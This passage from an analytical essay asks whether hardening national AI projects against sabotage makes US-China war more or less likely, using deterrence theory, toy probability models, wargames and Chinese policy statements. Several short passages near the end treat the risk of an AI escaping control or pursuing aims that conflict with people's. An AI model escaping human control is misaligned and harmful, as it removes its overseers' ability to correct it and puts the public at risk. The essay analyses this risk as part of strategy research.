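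Gerson (2010) concluded in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that the Soviet approaches to foreign governments had done much to make the threat believable. In the formula, q rose from almost zero to an alarming level within a few weeks, although the Soviet Union never attacked. Soviet leaders also lacked an easy alternative, because they feared that China's larger army would overwhelm them in a non-nuclear war. A rival that could not sabotage a hardened AI project would lack an easy alternative too.

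After agreeing to talk, however, China gave up almost nothing, and the two countries did not settle the dispute for more than a decade. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this a "feeble" success, while Downes and Glaser reply that Moscow had demanded only talks. China may instead have agreed to talk because it had heard from Romanian diplomats that Washington wanted better relations, and expected talks with Moscow to help bring that about.

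The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear programme but never demanded that China give it up, and the programme continued. China carried out two nuclear tests in late September 1969, at the height of the crisis. It also responded by moving people and industry to safer places, which is a kind of hardening. A rival that used a similar threat to demand talks about AI might succeed, but if it demanded an end to the project, it would be asking for far more than China conceded then.

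### Would Washington believe Beijing?

Delaney has estimated how likely it is that China could hold back an American superintelligence project through threats and attacks. The estimate has three parts:

- a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence
- if so, a 60% chance that China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months
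- if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplied together, these estimates give about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but they can show what hardening would change.

The 60% estimate for an attack covers everything from hacking to nuclear strikes, and Delaney thinks each harsher method is less likely than the one before it. Hacking and covert sabotage would probably not delay a well-hardened project by six months, so the estimate would have to fall. If it fell to 10%, the overall chance would drop from 25% to about 4%. The chance that the United States backs down might also fall, because Delaney based it partly on China's ability to do real damage without nuclear weapons. Delaney's other reason, that Americans would badly want to avoid a major war, would be at least as strong as before.

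Even so, the threat could deter some owners. If there is a 70% chance that China is alarmed and a 10% chance that it then attacks, the overall chance of an attack, q, is about 7%. If the attack meant a major war with damage of 1,000, the expected damage would be 70. That would stop an owner who stood to gain 15 or 50, but not one who stood to gain 200.

American officials might put q lower than this. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so Washington could mistake a serious threat for another empty one. Khrushchev similarly damaged his credibility over Berlin by setting deadlines and then extending or cancelling them. Many influential people in China also doubt that current AI methods will lead to superintelligence. If Washington knows this, it may not believe that China's leaders are frightened enough to fight.

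Hardening also makes it more difficult for China to show that it is serious by escalating step by step. A failed hack shows some willingness to take risks, but much less than one that wrecks a month's work. China would have to use other signals, such as military alerts, which the Americans might think were about Taiwan. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American AI facilities would seem far less outlandish, and q would be higher.

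#### Missiles that could carry either kind of warhead

China might threaten a missile strike with ordinary explosives, hoping to keep it limited. Its DF-41 and DF-5B missiles can reach the United States, but Delaney doubts that China could use them in a way that showed the Americans the warheads were not nuclear. Washington would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether they were.

This makes such a strike less likely, because China's leaders would know that the United States might answer with nuclear weapons. It also makes the threat more frightening. If Washington saw a 5% chance of a missile strike, and a 20% chance that the strike would lead to nuclear war, the nuclear risk alone would be 1% and would weigh 10, even if China never threatened nuclear war. This resembles the kind of threat Schelling described, except that China would presumably prefer not to leave anything to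 chance.

### If the hardened state makes threats of its own

The owner can act before rivals make threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack on them, and hide its progress so that rivals could not tell when or where to strike. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a world in which states sabotage each other without agreed limits.

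Kaufmann's objection to Dulles applies to this promise too. Nobody would expect the United States to destroy Chinese cities because someone had corrupted a training run. If China put the probability of retaliation, q, at 0.01 and the harm it would suffer at 1,000, the expected harm would be only 10, and China might reasonably ignore the promise. Retaliation for a large attack on American territory is much easier to believe, and at q = 0.5 the expected harm would be 500.

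Hardening and retaliation therefore work quite well together. Hardening protects against small attacks that a threat of retaliation would not deter, while the threat discourages attacks too large for hardening to stop. The attacks that remain possible after hardening are also mainly open ones, whose source is obvious. Attacks of intermediate size would be the difficult cases. It is hard to say what the United States would do if a missile destroyed a remote data centre and killed six people. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks even the defender is uncertain how much harm would trigger a nuclear response.

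Mueller discusses several ways to make retaliation more believable, but each has a drawback. A leader can make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, but American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to act on such promises in the past decade. An explicit red line makes a threat clearer, but it shows the rival how far it can safely go. A government could put its data centres near cities, so that any strike would kill many people and make retaliation more likely, but the MAIM proposal sensibly recommends building them away from cities.

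A threat to retaliate only against the rival's AI industry would be easier to believe, but it might not deter a state that was losing the race. Mueller and his RAND colleagues compare this to chess, where a player may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

A promise of massive retaliation would probably make most rivals less willing to carry out a threat of war, but it would do less to restrain a government that already expected to lose everything. Both sides would then have publicly committed themselves to fight, and the crisis would work like the auction Fearon describes, with each side waiting for the other to back down.

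Secrecy could make that auction harder to end. An owner that hides its progress may avoid some threats, because the rival will not know the project has reached a dangerous stage. But if the rival finds out and demands that the work stop, the owner will have trouble proving it has complied. The rival might attack anyway, and an owner that expects this has little reason to give in.

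## Does hardening make each crisis more dangerous?

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation". They give no figures, but the warning should be taken seriously because a rival that has lost its milder options may have to make bigger decisions on worse information, and may feel that it is running out of time. They also think that any race to superintelligence would be dangerous, so a hardened race should be compared with an exposed one, both on how often crises happen and on how dangerous each one is.

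### Fewer steps before the last one

A rival that wants a project stopped has to persuade the owner that it would fight. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance of this, and will stop work only if its estimate rises above 60%. The rival then carries out a risky act of sabotage, which a determined government would attempt 80% of the time and a bluffing one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the owner's estimate should rise to 50%. A second such act raises it to 80%, so the owner stops work before anyone has fired a missile.

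If hardening rules out sabotage, the rival may be able to do little more than issue warnings. A bluffer can do that as easily as a determined government, so the owner still sees a 20% chance that the rival is not bluffing, and continues the work despite that risk.

Small steps also help states find out where the limits are. Hendrycks and Khoja defend somewhat vague red lines, noting that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly how Washington would respond. Hardening a project would leave the limits just as vague, but the rival could no longer use an early act of sabotage to correct a misunderstanding.

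This argument probably overstates how much hardening limits a rival's ability to show resolve. Covert sabotage is a poor signal, because an owner that blames a software fault for a ruined training run learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Only open or easily traced attacks signal resolve clearly, and those are also the most likely to provoke retaliation. A rival can also show resolve in other ways, such as imposing sanctions that hurt its own economy. Sanctions work slowly, but they can be a convincing signal even if they don't stop the project.

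### A project that rivals cannot see

Some kinds of hardening also hide a project. Vetting staff keeps out spies as well as saboteurs, isolated networks are hard to spy on from outside, and satellites can't photograph a data center inside a mountain. If the project belongs to a secretive government and has no customers, a rival can't judge its progress by trying its products either.

Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that the United States and China would struggle to follow each other's progress even without such measures. Better algorithms are especially hard to spot. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models.

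Arnold distinguishes false negatives, where a state misses a real breakthrough and its rival gets superintelligence first, from false positives, where a state sees a threat that isn't there. For example, American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Hardening could produce more false positives, because a government worried mainly about theft or supply cuts might also stockpile chips and move equipment underground.

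Beijing might lose more information from tighter security in the United States than Washington would from similar measures in China. Arnold thinks China can currently learn about its rival's work more easily, because security at American labs is lax and Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. Leading Chinese companies have also released many of their models openly, which gives Americans something to study.

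#### Does worse information lead to war?

Whether hardening makes each crisis more dangerous depends on how worried the rival already is. Suppose a rival would lose 200 if a project succeeded and 60 if it went to war, and assume for simplicity that war would always stop the project. The rival then expects to lose less by fighting if it thinks the project has more than a 30% chance of succeeding.

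| Rival's starting estimate that the project will succeed | If spies can find out for certain | If the rival learns nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Attacks 20% of the time | Never attacks |
| 40% | Attacks 40% of the time | Always attacks |

Secrecy therefore makes war less likely with a sceptical rival and more likely with an alarmed one. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about the other side's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. This describes the rival in the first row. Arnold worries more about a fearful superpower that sees signs of a breakthrough and concludes that waiting is too dangerous, which is closer to the rival in the second row. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an English abstract posted under a Spanish title, allows for both reactions.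 Uncertainty about AGI might add to the pressure for preventive action, or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

As AI improves, Arnold's case probably becomes the more relevant one, because each visible advance raises a rival's starting estimate. Root also finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough makes the contest between the United States and China less stable. A rival can't rule out such weapons if it can't see inside the project.

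But hardening can also remove one motive for war. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near, and so decides to attack first. An owner whose project can survive an attack has much less reason to attack first. If only one side hardens, the other still fears attack and now knows less about what its rival is doing.

### The years before the bunker is finished

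A hardened data centre takes years to build, and during that time a rival can see that its chance to attack is disappearing. A government that would otherwise have waited may then attack.

Suppose a limited strike on a project would work 60% of the time and the rival would lose 25 by striking. The project has a 50% chance of turning out to be dangerous. Stopping it is worth 100 to the rival if it is dangerous and nothing otherwise. A strike today is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 25 = 5 to the rival.

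If the rival waits a year, it will know whether the project is dangerous and can strike only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 100 − 25) = 17.5, so the rival waits.

Then the rival learns that the project will move within the year into a bunker, where a strike would have only a 5% chance of working. A strike after the move would not be worthwhile, so the rival gains nothing by waiting and attacks now. It does so even though the project is still as likely as not to be harmless and the rival is no more afraid of it than before.

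An owner might say it was only protecting its property, but rivals might not believe this. Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as proof of hostile intent when a state also ignores demands for talks and transparency and carries on after milder sabotage. Other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". A state that agreed to talks and explained what it was building would fit this description much less well.

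A closing window does not always lead to an attack. In 2012, as Iran moved enrichment work to Fordow, Ehud Barak warned that its nuclear programme was about to enter a "zone of immunity" from Israeli bombs, but Israel did not attack for another thirteen years. However, Israel could still hope for American help against Fordow, so its window never fully closed, whereas China's might close completely.

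The danger is also greatest when a rival can see the protection being built and estimate when it will be ready. Satellites can track the digging of a tunnel, but not better passwords or stricter vetting, which also take effect gradually. And if Mazarr is right that neither superpower could stop the other's AI industry with conventional strikes, a rival would gain little by striking before a bunker in Nevada or Sichuan was finished. A smaller country with one large campus has more reason to worry about being attacked during construction.

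Starting the hardening early would help, because a rival that doesn't yet expect superintelligence has little reason to attack a building site. But an owner that slowed its research to pay for the work could prolong a dangerous period. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can easily miscalculate, and that faster development could make relations more stable. Even if that is right, it would do little to reassure a rival that expected to lose.

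### When an AI dispute meets a crisis over Taiwan

The United States and China could easily face a dispute over AI and a crisis over Taiwan at the same time. China claims the island as its territory, and both countries want the advanced chips made there. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise for members of two congressional committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the scenario, which combined a crisis over Taiwan with cyberattacks run by AI.

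Defense One (2026) compares the scenario to long-standing worries about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. American officials say the group has spent years infiltrating power, water, transport and communications systems so it could disrupt them in a future conflict. An intruder in a power company's network might therefore be preparing to black out a data centre or to delay American forces on their way to Taiwan. Investigators could take months to find out which in a calm year, but the president might have to decide the same day during a blockade.

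This could happen without hardening, but hardening might make it more likely. A government that can't get into its rival's laboratory has to apply pressure somewhere else, and the chip supply is an obvious target. For China, that would mean putting pressure on Taiwan. A naval exercise meant as a warning about AI could look like the beginning of an invasion, and American reinforcements sent in reply could look to Beijing like preparation for war.

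A secret AI project would also make the military balance harder to judge. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews the concern that AI could change how states see the balance of power and so cause unintended escalation. In a Taiwan crisis, Chinese commanders might wonder whether a hidden American project had already produced something that would defeat them, and whether they would be better off fighting immediately.

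Hardening could also make a crisis less dangerous. If China can't sabotage American AI projects, American investigators will find fewer Chinese intruders in sensitive networks when tension over Taiwan is high, and will have fewer chances to misread them. But if Chinese hackers turn to the power grid instead, the danger of a misunderstanding grows.

### Why crises might become rarer

Sabotage is tempting partly because it demands little of the attacker. In Arnold's example of the stockpiled chips, false information leads American officials to begin sabotage they had already planned, possibly without anyone reviewing the decision. If sabotage can't work, the same information leads them to discuss whether to start a war, and someone will probably ask for better evidence. Mueller observes that denial fails to deter attacks that demand little, which gives some reason for hope here, because a state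 should attack less often if its only remaining options demand a lot.

Small attacks can also grow into large wars. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence would lead a state to sabotage a rival too early and set off an escalation. Limited strikes carry an even greater risk. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, calls military strikes on Chinese data centres the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Removing the option of small attacks would prevent some of these wars.

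Finally, leaders are usually careful when they can see how much damage a war would do. A government can persuade itself that a hack will stay secret or that a strike on one building will stay limited, but it can hardly believe this of a large attack on a nuclear power. The United States was careful with North Korea, but desperate leaders may not be, as Mueller's example of Japan in 1941 shows. Hendrycks and Khoja predict panic, which in effect means they expect AI to produce more desperate leaders like Japan's than careful ones like America's.

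### How many crises, and how dangerous is each?

Hardening could make each crisis more dangerous and still reduce the overall risk of war, if it made crises rare enough. If *n* crises are independent and each has a probability *r* of ending in war, the chance of at least one war is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The figures below are invented to show how the two effects combine.

| Situation | Crises | Risk of war in each | Overall risk of war |
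|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed project | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| Hardened project, with fewer crises | 2 | 8% | 15.4% |
| Hardened project, with very few crises | 1 | 8% | 8% |

In both hardened cases, each crisis is eight times as dangerous as before. Hardening therefore reduces the overall risk if it prevents nine of the ten crises, but not if it prevents only eight. If two crises remain, the risk in each would have to be below about 4.9% for hardening to reduce the overall risk. Showing only that hardening makes crises deadlier, or only that it makes them less common, doesn't settle whether it reduces the overall risk.

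The table leaves out the risk of war during construction. In the last row, hardening lowers the overall risk from 9.6% to 8%. A 1.7% chance of war while the bunker was being built would cancel that small gain, and a 10% chance would bring the total to about 17%, the worst result of all.

It also leaves out the damage done by crises that don't end in war. Suppose the owner would lose 1,000 in a war, and also loses 5 to sabotage in each of the ten crises over an exposed project. Its expected loss is then about 96 from war and 50 from sabotage, or 146 in total. The expected loss from two crises over a hardened project is 154. These totals are nearly equal, although war is much more likely with the hardened project. But this calculation measures lost computing time and lost cities on the same scale, and most citizens would probably put the loss from a nuclear war far above 1,000.

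Real crises are not independent either. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders, which made later crises somewhat safer. Ten minor disputes over sabotage could similarly teach two governments how the other reacts, but they could also leave one government determined not to back down again. A state with no earlier disputes to learn from would have to handle its first serious AI crisis without practice, which is perhaps the best reason to think the risk in that crisis would be well above 1%.

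### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear strategists have long known that preventing one kind of conflict can encourage another. When two states can destroy each other, neither wants a major war. But because each expects the other to avoid one too, both may feel safer starting smaller fights. Glenn Snyder described this in the 1960s, and it is called the stability-instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and the two countries fought for about two months without escalating to a full-scale war.

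For an exposed AI project, the theory predicts frequent sabotage and very little major war. Hardening blocks the sabotage, but the rival still has its motive for conflict and still fears nuclear retaliation, so in theory the rival should look for other small fights instead of starting a large one.

*Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames Report* (2020), from the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes war games in which the American side invested in advanced technology to strengthen its conventional forces. Experts playing China and Russia paid for proxy forces, cyber operations, propaganda and, in China's case, foreign infrastructure instead of trying to match that investment, because they thought these indirect methods could offset the American advantage. The games were about military investment, not AI laboratories, but a hardened project would present a rival with a similar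 problem.

If the theory holds, hardening would make an attack on the project itself less likely without making crises much rarer. Crises would instead arise over shipping, allies or power grids, where each side knows less about what the other will tolerate. This is less frightening than what Hendrycks and Khoja describe, but it means the last row of the table, which has a single crisis, seems optimistic.

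However, the stable half of the paradox depends on both sides keeping the ability to retaliate. A government that believed superintelligence was about to take that ability away would have less reason to avoid a major war now, since it might be unable to threaten one later. Even if Fearon is right that AI could not take that ability away, the paradox would give the least protection when the rival's leaders were most afraid of losing it.

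### Games about the AI race

Researchers have begun to test such situations in games where people play the governments. RAND designed one, Breakwater, to explore the risks of instability in the AI rivalry between the United States and China. RAND lists the overview and initial observations as a 2026 publication.

Intelligence Rising is an older role-playing game about the AI race, usually played by four teams representing AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. The game's developers say that this concern has grown over time. In their experience, disrupting the chip supply also slows AI progress without stopping it, and makes the situation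 less stable. This supports the worry that pressure applied outside the laboratory would create its own dangers.

The developers' observations show that players can resort to force over AI, but not how often real leaders would. Some players may use force only to see what happens. The game also hasn't been used to compare hardened projects with exposed ones, so it can't show whether players took military action because they lacked milder options.

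*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

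Those procedures are slow, but officials would be most likely to notice a false alarm while following them. If a hardened project hid its progress until late, its rival would have less time to respond, and advisers who wanted to skip the usual review would more easily get their way.

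## If rivals stop making threats, what do they do instead?

In the simple model, a rival that gives up on both sabotage and war does nothing. A real government in the same position would look for other ways to protect itself. It could race harder, copy the leader's work, harden its own project, strengthen its nuclear forces or bargain. Hardening the leader's project makes some of these options more difficult but doesn't affect others.

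### Racing and copying

Few states have the money and chips to race. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Smaller budgets and American export controls make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match that computing power, and Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to help China's own chipmakers. As the rival, China would have to race mainly by getting more out of each chip, as its companies already do. The United States could spend more if it were the rival, while Russia could hardly race at all.

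A rival that finishes second may still do well in the end. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that being first to build advanced AI only starts a stream of benefits, which accidents caused by AI will reduce. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year and loses 40 to accidents, while a more careful follower starts two years later, gains the same and loses only 10. Six years after the leader starts, their total net gains are equal, and from then on the follower is ahead. A rival that believed this could accept second place, unless it expected the leader to use the two-year lead to dominate it.

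Copying AGI costs less than racing to build it, and Mueller has suggested that China might let the Americans reach it first and then copy the technology. Sabotage would damage the work that a government with this plan hoped to steal, so a project that leaks has some protection from attack.

The network controls and staff vetting that keep out saboteurs also keep out thieves. Hardening a project therefore takes away theft, the rival's easiest way to keep up, as well as sabotage, its mildest way to fight. A government that had been content to follow might then start to worry about being left behind permanently.

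A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese labs, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar activity. Brookings considers distillation only part of the reason for China's progress, since Chinese labs have also published real innovations. A company with millions of customers can't easily prevent distillation, but a secret government project with no customers can. Americans have less need to steal, because they can download most of the leading Chinese models for free.

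### Hardening, nuclear forces and bargaining

Hardening its own project would not help a rival catch up any faster, but it would make the rival safer from a leader that wanted to keep a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack by such a leader more likely than one by the state that is behind. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that most measures that protect AI add little to a state's power to attack, so two states that harden their projects need not alarm each other as they would by building up their armies. Hardening may also be easier to impose in China than in the United States, where private companies own most of the infrastructure and may resist measures that slow them down.

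Strengthening nuclear forces addresses a different fear, that an opponent with superintelligence could destroy or block a state's nuclear arsenal before the state could retaliate. Any nuclear-armed state can do this, however secure the opponent's AI project is. Fearon lists steps that even a state without AGI could take, such as adding decoys, building missiles that change course unpredictably, and cutting nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Andrew Lim suggested to Fearon that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, states could move them to large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

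Russia has already done something similar. American missile defences, and the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them, seem to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

Fearon acknowledges that this kind of arms race is dangerous as well as expensive. A state that feared interference might program its missiles before launch and then be unable to redirect them. So a rival that had stopped threatening war over AI could still make an accidental nuclear war more likely. New weapons also take years to build, and would not help against economic decline or an AI that had escaped control.

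The last option is to bargain. RAND researchers think some cooperation would probably benefit both the United States and China, but would take deliberate diplomacy. Hardening weakens the rival's bargaining position, because the rival can no longer offer to stop its sabotage in return for concessions. It could still offer restraint over Taiwan, or help against terrorists who use AI. The rival would do better to negotiate early, while the AI project's owner still has something to fear from it.

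The two governments have at least begun to talk. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

### Two strategies that would welcome this

Some strategists would welcome rivals doing any of this instead of threatening each other. Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium, and argues that MAIM contradicts the lesson of the Cold War because nuclear peace rested on secure retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides preparing to strike first.

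Resilient Equilibrium has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and Washington would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like a bid to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would follow foreign AI programmes closely and watch for signs of misuse or loss of control.
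- **Investment.** It would keep developing and using AI so that it never fell far behind.
- **Resilience.** It would protect its AI infrastructure against a first strike, and prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. The two countries trust each other too little for the promises alone to settle rivals' fears, but the promises would give later agreements something to build on.

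The proposal depends on AI advantages arriving gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to be much stronger in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test an AI's discoveries, and factories would have to make its products. In biology or strategic decision-making, cause and effect may be too complex for more intelligence to bring a proportionate advantage. If advantages do arrive gradually, no government would face a single moment when it had to attack or lose everything.

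Frelinger and Mueller have a similar aim in their AGI Rideout strategy. The name recalls the Cold War goal of riding out a nuclear attack and still being able to retaliate. They want the United States to make its AI industry hard to disable and to become able to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Their priority is to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many choices open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

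An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the plan in more detail, including two new American agencies, one to monitor foreign AI and another to speed up the response. The review also explains why the strategy's designers distrust an all-out sprint. A sprint makes sense only if the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack, the lead lasts and society copes with the disruption. If each of these independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third.

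The reviewer thinks the plan contradicts itself, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet rely on intelligence to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time. Spotting a missile defence system is probably easier than judging how close a rival is to AGI, since the system needs factories and visible tests, but a new cyberweapon needs neither. The reviewer also thinks China could mistake American hardening for preparation to seize a monopoly. Mazarr's promises might reduce that fear, but even if Washington promised not to attack Chinese data centres, Beijing would still not know how Washington would act once it had superintelligence.

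### Does China think the winner takes all?

Both strategies would work much better if Chinese leaders did not think that losing the AI race would ruin them. Mazarr reads most reports as showing that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

Other observers mostly agree. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings finds that Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) says Chinese officials care most about spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China*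 (2026) adds that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using the technology to tear society apart.

Chinese leaders say much the same in public. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) quotes Xi as saying in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation instead of one country's solo. In November, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, urged states to oppose putting their own security above that of others. State media aimed at foreigners carry similar appeals, such as China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe, since a privately alarmed government might say the same.

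Some Chinese experts disagree. Huang Ping, an academic in Shenzhen, calls the race a "knockout game" in which China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford*). But Huang recommends racing harder, by backing open-source AI and moving basic research from state universities to companies. That suggests fear of losing need not lead to threats, although someone who favored sabotage would be unlikely to say so in a public article.

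Chinese views may also be changing. In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with people's and which could endanger humanity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though the article did not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs, who reports both, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts had said for years that China was not even "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI was coming.

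In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja advise Americans to assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as their own. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence so far suggests that China's leaders don't see the race as winner-take-all. If they stayed silent about a hardened American project today, it would probably be because they had accepted it. Their views could change within months, though, and a government would rely on a bunker for many years.

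### Is progress still gradual?

Mazarr concedes that governments might behave very differently if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. The most likely such threshold is the point at which AI systems do most of the research needed to improve AI.

That point looks closer than it did when these strategists formed their assumptions. Epoch AI has measured a speed-up in progress, and Chinese developers now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea". In 2025 Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, an assumption that now looks doubtful. Mueller also assumed that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it.

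But faster progress has not yet given anyone a long lead. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, even as the United States tightened its export controls. Among users of one popular coding tool, the favourite model changed almost every month in 2025. A lead lost that quickly is hardly decisive. However, outsiders can compare only released models, so they could miss a lead held by a secret project.

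A short lead could also become much more valuable once AI did the research. Suppose the leader automates its research three months before the follower, and both get the same increase in speed.

| Speed of automated research | Leader's head start in time | Leader's head start in progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 times faster | 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 times faster | 3 months | 15 months |
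| 10 times faster | 3 months | 30 months |

In the last row, the follower is still only three months behind the leader, but those three months amount to two and a half years of ordinary progress. If the follower could steal the leader's automated researcher as soon as it was ready, the gap would almost disappear. Theft would therefore help the follower most at the stage when a careful leader would have made it impossible.

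Even slow progress could leave a rival permanently behind. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models two economies in which a lead in technology can produce further leads in AI use, hardware and sometimes capital. Under some conditions, the gap widens until the follower can no longer compete. This complicates Mazarr's argument, because gradual progress would prevent a sudden crisis but not domination, and the rival might never find a good moment to object.

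The assumption of gradual progress is more plausible for military power that depends on physical things. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained troops and thousands of small decisions, and faster AI research would not remove those delays. Cyber operations are a more likely source of sudden advantage. Fearon accepts that if only one side could disable the other's military networks, that side's conventional forces might become much stronger, at least for a while.

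Whether a state can still retaliate with nuclear weapons also depends partly on how quickly it can adapt to AI advances. If AI weakened its arsenal within months, but adding submarines and decoys took years, the state would be more exposed in the meantime. It would still have some protection, because its enemy could not test a disarming strike in advance and could lose its own cities if the strike failed.

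### When nobody outside can stop the project

Nuclear retaliation can deter a government, but not an AI that no government controls. Mazarr plans for loss of control, but treats it as one of many separate dangers that a well-prepared society could survive. If an accident were too large to survive, foreign governments could not intervene early at a hardened site. The owner could still shut the project down if it noticed the problem in time and was willing to lose its lead.

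Competition makes owners less willing to take precautions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that commercial rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. If two hardened projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. If both rush and each doubles its risk, that chance rises to 19%. A rival that races instead of making threats could therefore make war less likely but leave the world no safer overall.

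This objection is weaker if outsiders were never much of a safeguard, as MIRI's doubts about sabotage imply. But even a delay could give the owner's engineers time to find a fault, and hardening would remove that chance.

A silent rival may also be waiting to attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues point out that a state that completes superintelligence before anyone attacks could probably prevent any later attack. A rival that meant to attack would therefore have to do so before the project was finished, and would have good reason to keep quiet until it did.

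The owner therefore learns very little from its rival's silence. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is planning a last-minute attack. A rival that has given up will always stay silent, and one planning an attack will stay silent 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the owner's estimate should fall only to about 18% after it hears nothing.

The owner might learn more from the rival's spending. A government that invests in robots, factories and its own data centres is at least preparing for a future in which the other side's project succeeds. China is doing this now, but a state could do all of it and still prepare an attack as insurance.

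A rival can time a last-minute attack only if it knows how close the project is to superintelligence. If the project is well hidden, the rival may notice nothing until the owner has superintelligence. There would then be no war over the project, and everyone else would depend on the owner's intentions and its ability to control the superintelligence.

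## Can states keep a way to stop a project short of war?

A rival that can neither see nor disrupt a hardened project has to trust its owner or threaten war. Some strategists therefore want states to deliberately leave their AI projects open to interference. A government that did this would give up protection, so it would want something in return, such as similar restraint by its rival.

### An agreement not to build bunkers

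*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes formal understandings that states will not fortify their AI data centres. Its model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles.

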